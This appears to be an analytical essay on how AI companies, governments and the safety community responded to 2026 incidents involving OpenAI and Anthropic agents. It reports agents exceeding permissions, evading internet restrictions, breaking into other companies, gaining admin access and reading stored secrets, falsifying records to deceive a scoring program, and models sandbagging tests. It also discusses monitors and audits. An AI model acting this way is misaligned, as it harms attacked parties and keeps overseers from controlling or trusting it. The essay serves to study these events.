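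The framework probably delayed Astra by only a few weeks and made its release safer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold, and two days later the company began to release it with restrictions on its hacking abilities. OpenAI had also been loosening the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model of critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026, with its models near the highest thresholds, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

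Anthropic is a useful comparison because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. In mid-August it said a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some training and outside hacking tests of unreleased models, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Both companies stopped some work, though only one still had a written duty to slow down. This suggests the incidents mattered more than the wording of either policy. But both companies employ many people from the safety community, so the comparison doesn't show what a company without them would have done.

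Anthropic had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in early April, according to Gizmodo, around the time it decided Mythos was too good at hacking for a public release. This was more than three months before it knew of any break-in, so embarrassment can't explain the move, though the company also had commercial reasons to protect its secrets.

Safety staff may have influenced OpenAI partly because they could leave. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The head of safety systems, the head of ethics and two other senior people with backgrounds in safety work had recently left. It isn't clear why they left, and Freedman was guessing that others would have followed. If he is right, supplying researchers gives the community a form of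 influence over companies that open letters don't.

Lawyers and politicians were also putting pressure on the companies. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states asked it to keep its documents. The subpoena came about a month after OpenAI first stopped some work, so it can't have caused the pause, although fear of lawsuits might have. By 10 August members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to avoid another scandal but also to keep releasing products.

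OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A two-week pause alone might have been enough to produce good headlines, so accepting this continuing increase suggests that OpenAI wanted to prevent another incident, whether out of conscience, self-interest or both.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter came out between the attack and OpenAI's announcement. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the letter's signatories as top safety experts who wanted countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Axios says the frontier companies signed it together. OpenAI called its pause "pacing", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, talked about building tools to coordinate pacing across laboratories and countries.

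The letter clearly influenced how OpenAI described the pause. There is less evidence that it caused the pause, because OpenAI had started shutting down risky work straight after discovering the attack, and it slowed down alone. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says pacing means laboratories give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. This definition is sensible, but it sets no minimum length for a slowdown, so a company that barely slows down could claim to be pacing itself.

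OpenAI stopped more work in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Nobody had reported public harm from this model, so the test results seem to be the immediate reason OpenAI shelved it. Safety researchers had for years pressed companies to run such tests. But an agent that exceeds its permissions is also a bad product, and after the recent scandals, another scandal would do the company more damage.

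On 28 September, the same day as the Reuters story, the British institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI had begun to release the model earlier that month. The institute can warn a company and the public, but it has no power to delay a release.

The White House accord on internal controls and outside audits followed a day later. Three of its six signatories, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had opposed SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory. The safety community had long argued for audits, but the companies accepted them only after their agents had broken into other companies and the president wanted a deal. The accord's first deadlines are still to come, so it has no results to judge.

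### Chan's review of the 2024 plan

Lawrence Chan, who worked on METR's original post about responsible scaling, reviewed the community's strategy in April 2026, before most of these events. In *Have we already lost?* (Chan, 2026), he says he does not think AI catastrophe has become both likely and beyond the community's control, but he thinks much of the community's 2024 plan has failed.

Chan is most disappointed by voluntary commitments. Most other developers wrote weaker policies than Anthropic, Anthropic loosened its own, and xAI had plausibly already broken its policy. AI was progressing so quickly that Chan couldn't rule out AI automating almost all coding by 2028, which left less time for everything else. The most ambitious technical research, including mechanistic interpretability, had not produced a major success. The American government had also turned openly against "AI safety".

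He also estimates that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. He doesn't think that is clearly bad, but it exposes the community to one company's mistakes and to its desire for profit and status. One commenter called the estimate exaggerated and pointed to the many safety organisations outside Anthropic. Another found it plausible for technical work but false for governance and public opinion.

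One of Chan's reasons for hope is that government institutes and company safety teams have survived, and many have grown. *Have we already lost?* also mentions that the public distrusts AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity, and that people respond more sensibly to concrete dangers than to abstract arguments. Anthropic's models now compete with OpenAI's, which many people doubted in 2024. The reason Chan gives most weight is that simple, trial-and-error methods of aligning models have kept working longer than some expected. Models were bad at acting covertly, the chains of thought of at least OpenAI's models were fairly honest, and nobody had seen models deliberately sabotage a laboratory's work.

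The events of July weakened some of these reasons. OpenAI's agents experimented with ways to falsify their own records, gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems, and could read 956 stored secrets. In the cases METR and Redwood examined, the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program and showed no sign of hiding from people, but the same tricks could deceive people too. Chan was right about chains of thought, since OpenAI's monitors could have used them to catch the agents. He was also right about concrete dangers, because companies that had been weakening their written promises stopped some work once their models attacked someone.

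### When safety measures do harm

Safety measures can increase risk if people trust them too much. Anthropic audits its models before release but admits that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Customers and officials may have taken the audits as a sign that the models were safe.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit catches half of these flaws, all of which the company fixes. A flaw then survives in 5% of models instead of 10%. But if the company trusts approved models with more access, so that each surviving flaw does three times as much damage, total expected damage rises by half. The extra trust would cancel the audit's benefit if it only doubled the damage. If the audit caught 90% of flaws, the damage from each surviving flaw would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit.

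This problem may get worse as models improve. The British institute found that models can deliberately do badly on tests when told to, and that its methods for detecting this were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task. By late 2025, though, it had not caught a model doing this without being asked.

A company can also use safety measures to look responsible. OpenAI can say that independent researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, although it chose the period they mainly studied and could remove information from their report. The White House accord might give Congress a reason to do nothing, as critics in 2023 feared the RSPs would.

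The July attack is a weak example of false assurance, because OpenAI's staff dismissed warnings and left monitors off, and no outside body had told them the tests were safe. The objection applies better to Anthropic, but the company has since added tests for the behaviour its audits missed, including a hacking task with no permitted solution.

Without the investigation by the nonprofits METR and Redwood, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. Limited access is better than none if the limits are public, as they were here. The argument that the accord displaced legislation is harder to answer, since nobody knows what Congress would have done without it. But Congress had passed no law to license AI companies before the accord, which suggests that a voluntary agreement was not the main obstacle.

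A useless filter would leave as little trace as one that averted a catastrophe. Defenders of safety measures often explain the lack of visible results by saying that averted catastrophes leave little trace, but this supports the community's case only where there is other evidence that a measure stops people from misusing AI, such as the hours that experts now need to break the best safeguards.

### What could be measured?

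Researchers could learn more without waiting for a disaster. The British institute could run the same jailbreak tests every year on models from companies with strict safety policies, weak ones and none. If companies with stricter policies consistently had better defences, that would strengthen the case that the policies caused the difference, though companies that care more about safety might both write stricter policies and build better defences.

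They could also measure how long it takes to notice an agent breaking its rules. Anthropic took about three months to find its first break-in. OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and the company began shutting down the tests on 19 July, nearly ten weeks later. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, which would show whether detection gets faster.

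Turning any of these figures into an amount of risk is much harder. In one of the British institute's studies, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who used only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI users would have. But writing a protocol is only one step towards making a weapon. To estimate how many deaths a filter prevents, researchers would also need to know how many people would try, how many the filter would stop, and how many of those would otherwise have succeeded. If each of these three guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten, the answer could be a thousand times too high or too low.

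People disagree even about how large the danger from loss of control is. The median estimate at Soares's Harvard event was about ten times the median among AI researchers, so a measure that removed 1% of the risk would be worth ten times as much by the first estimate as by the second. No published estimate of how much risk these measures have removed appears to be settled, and Chan doesn't offer one.
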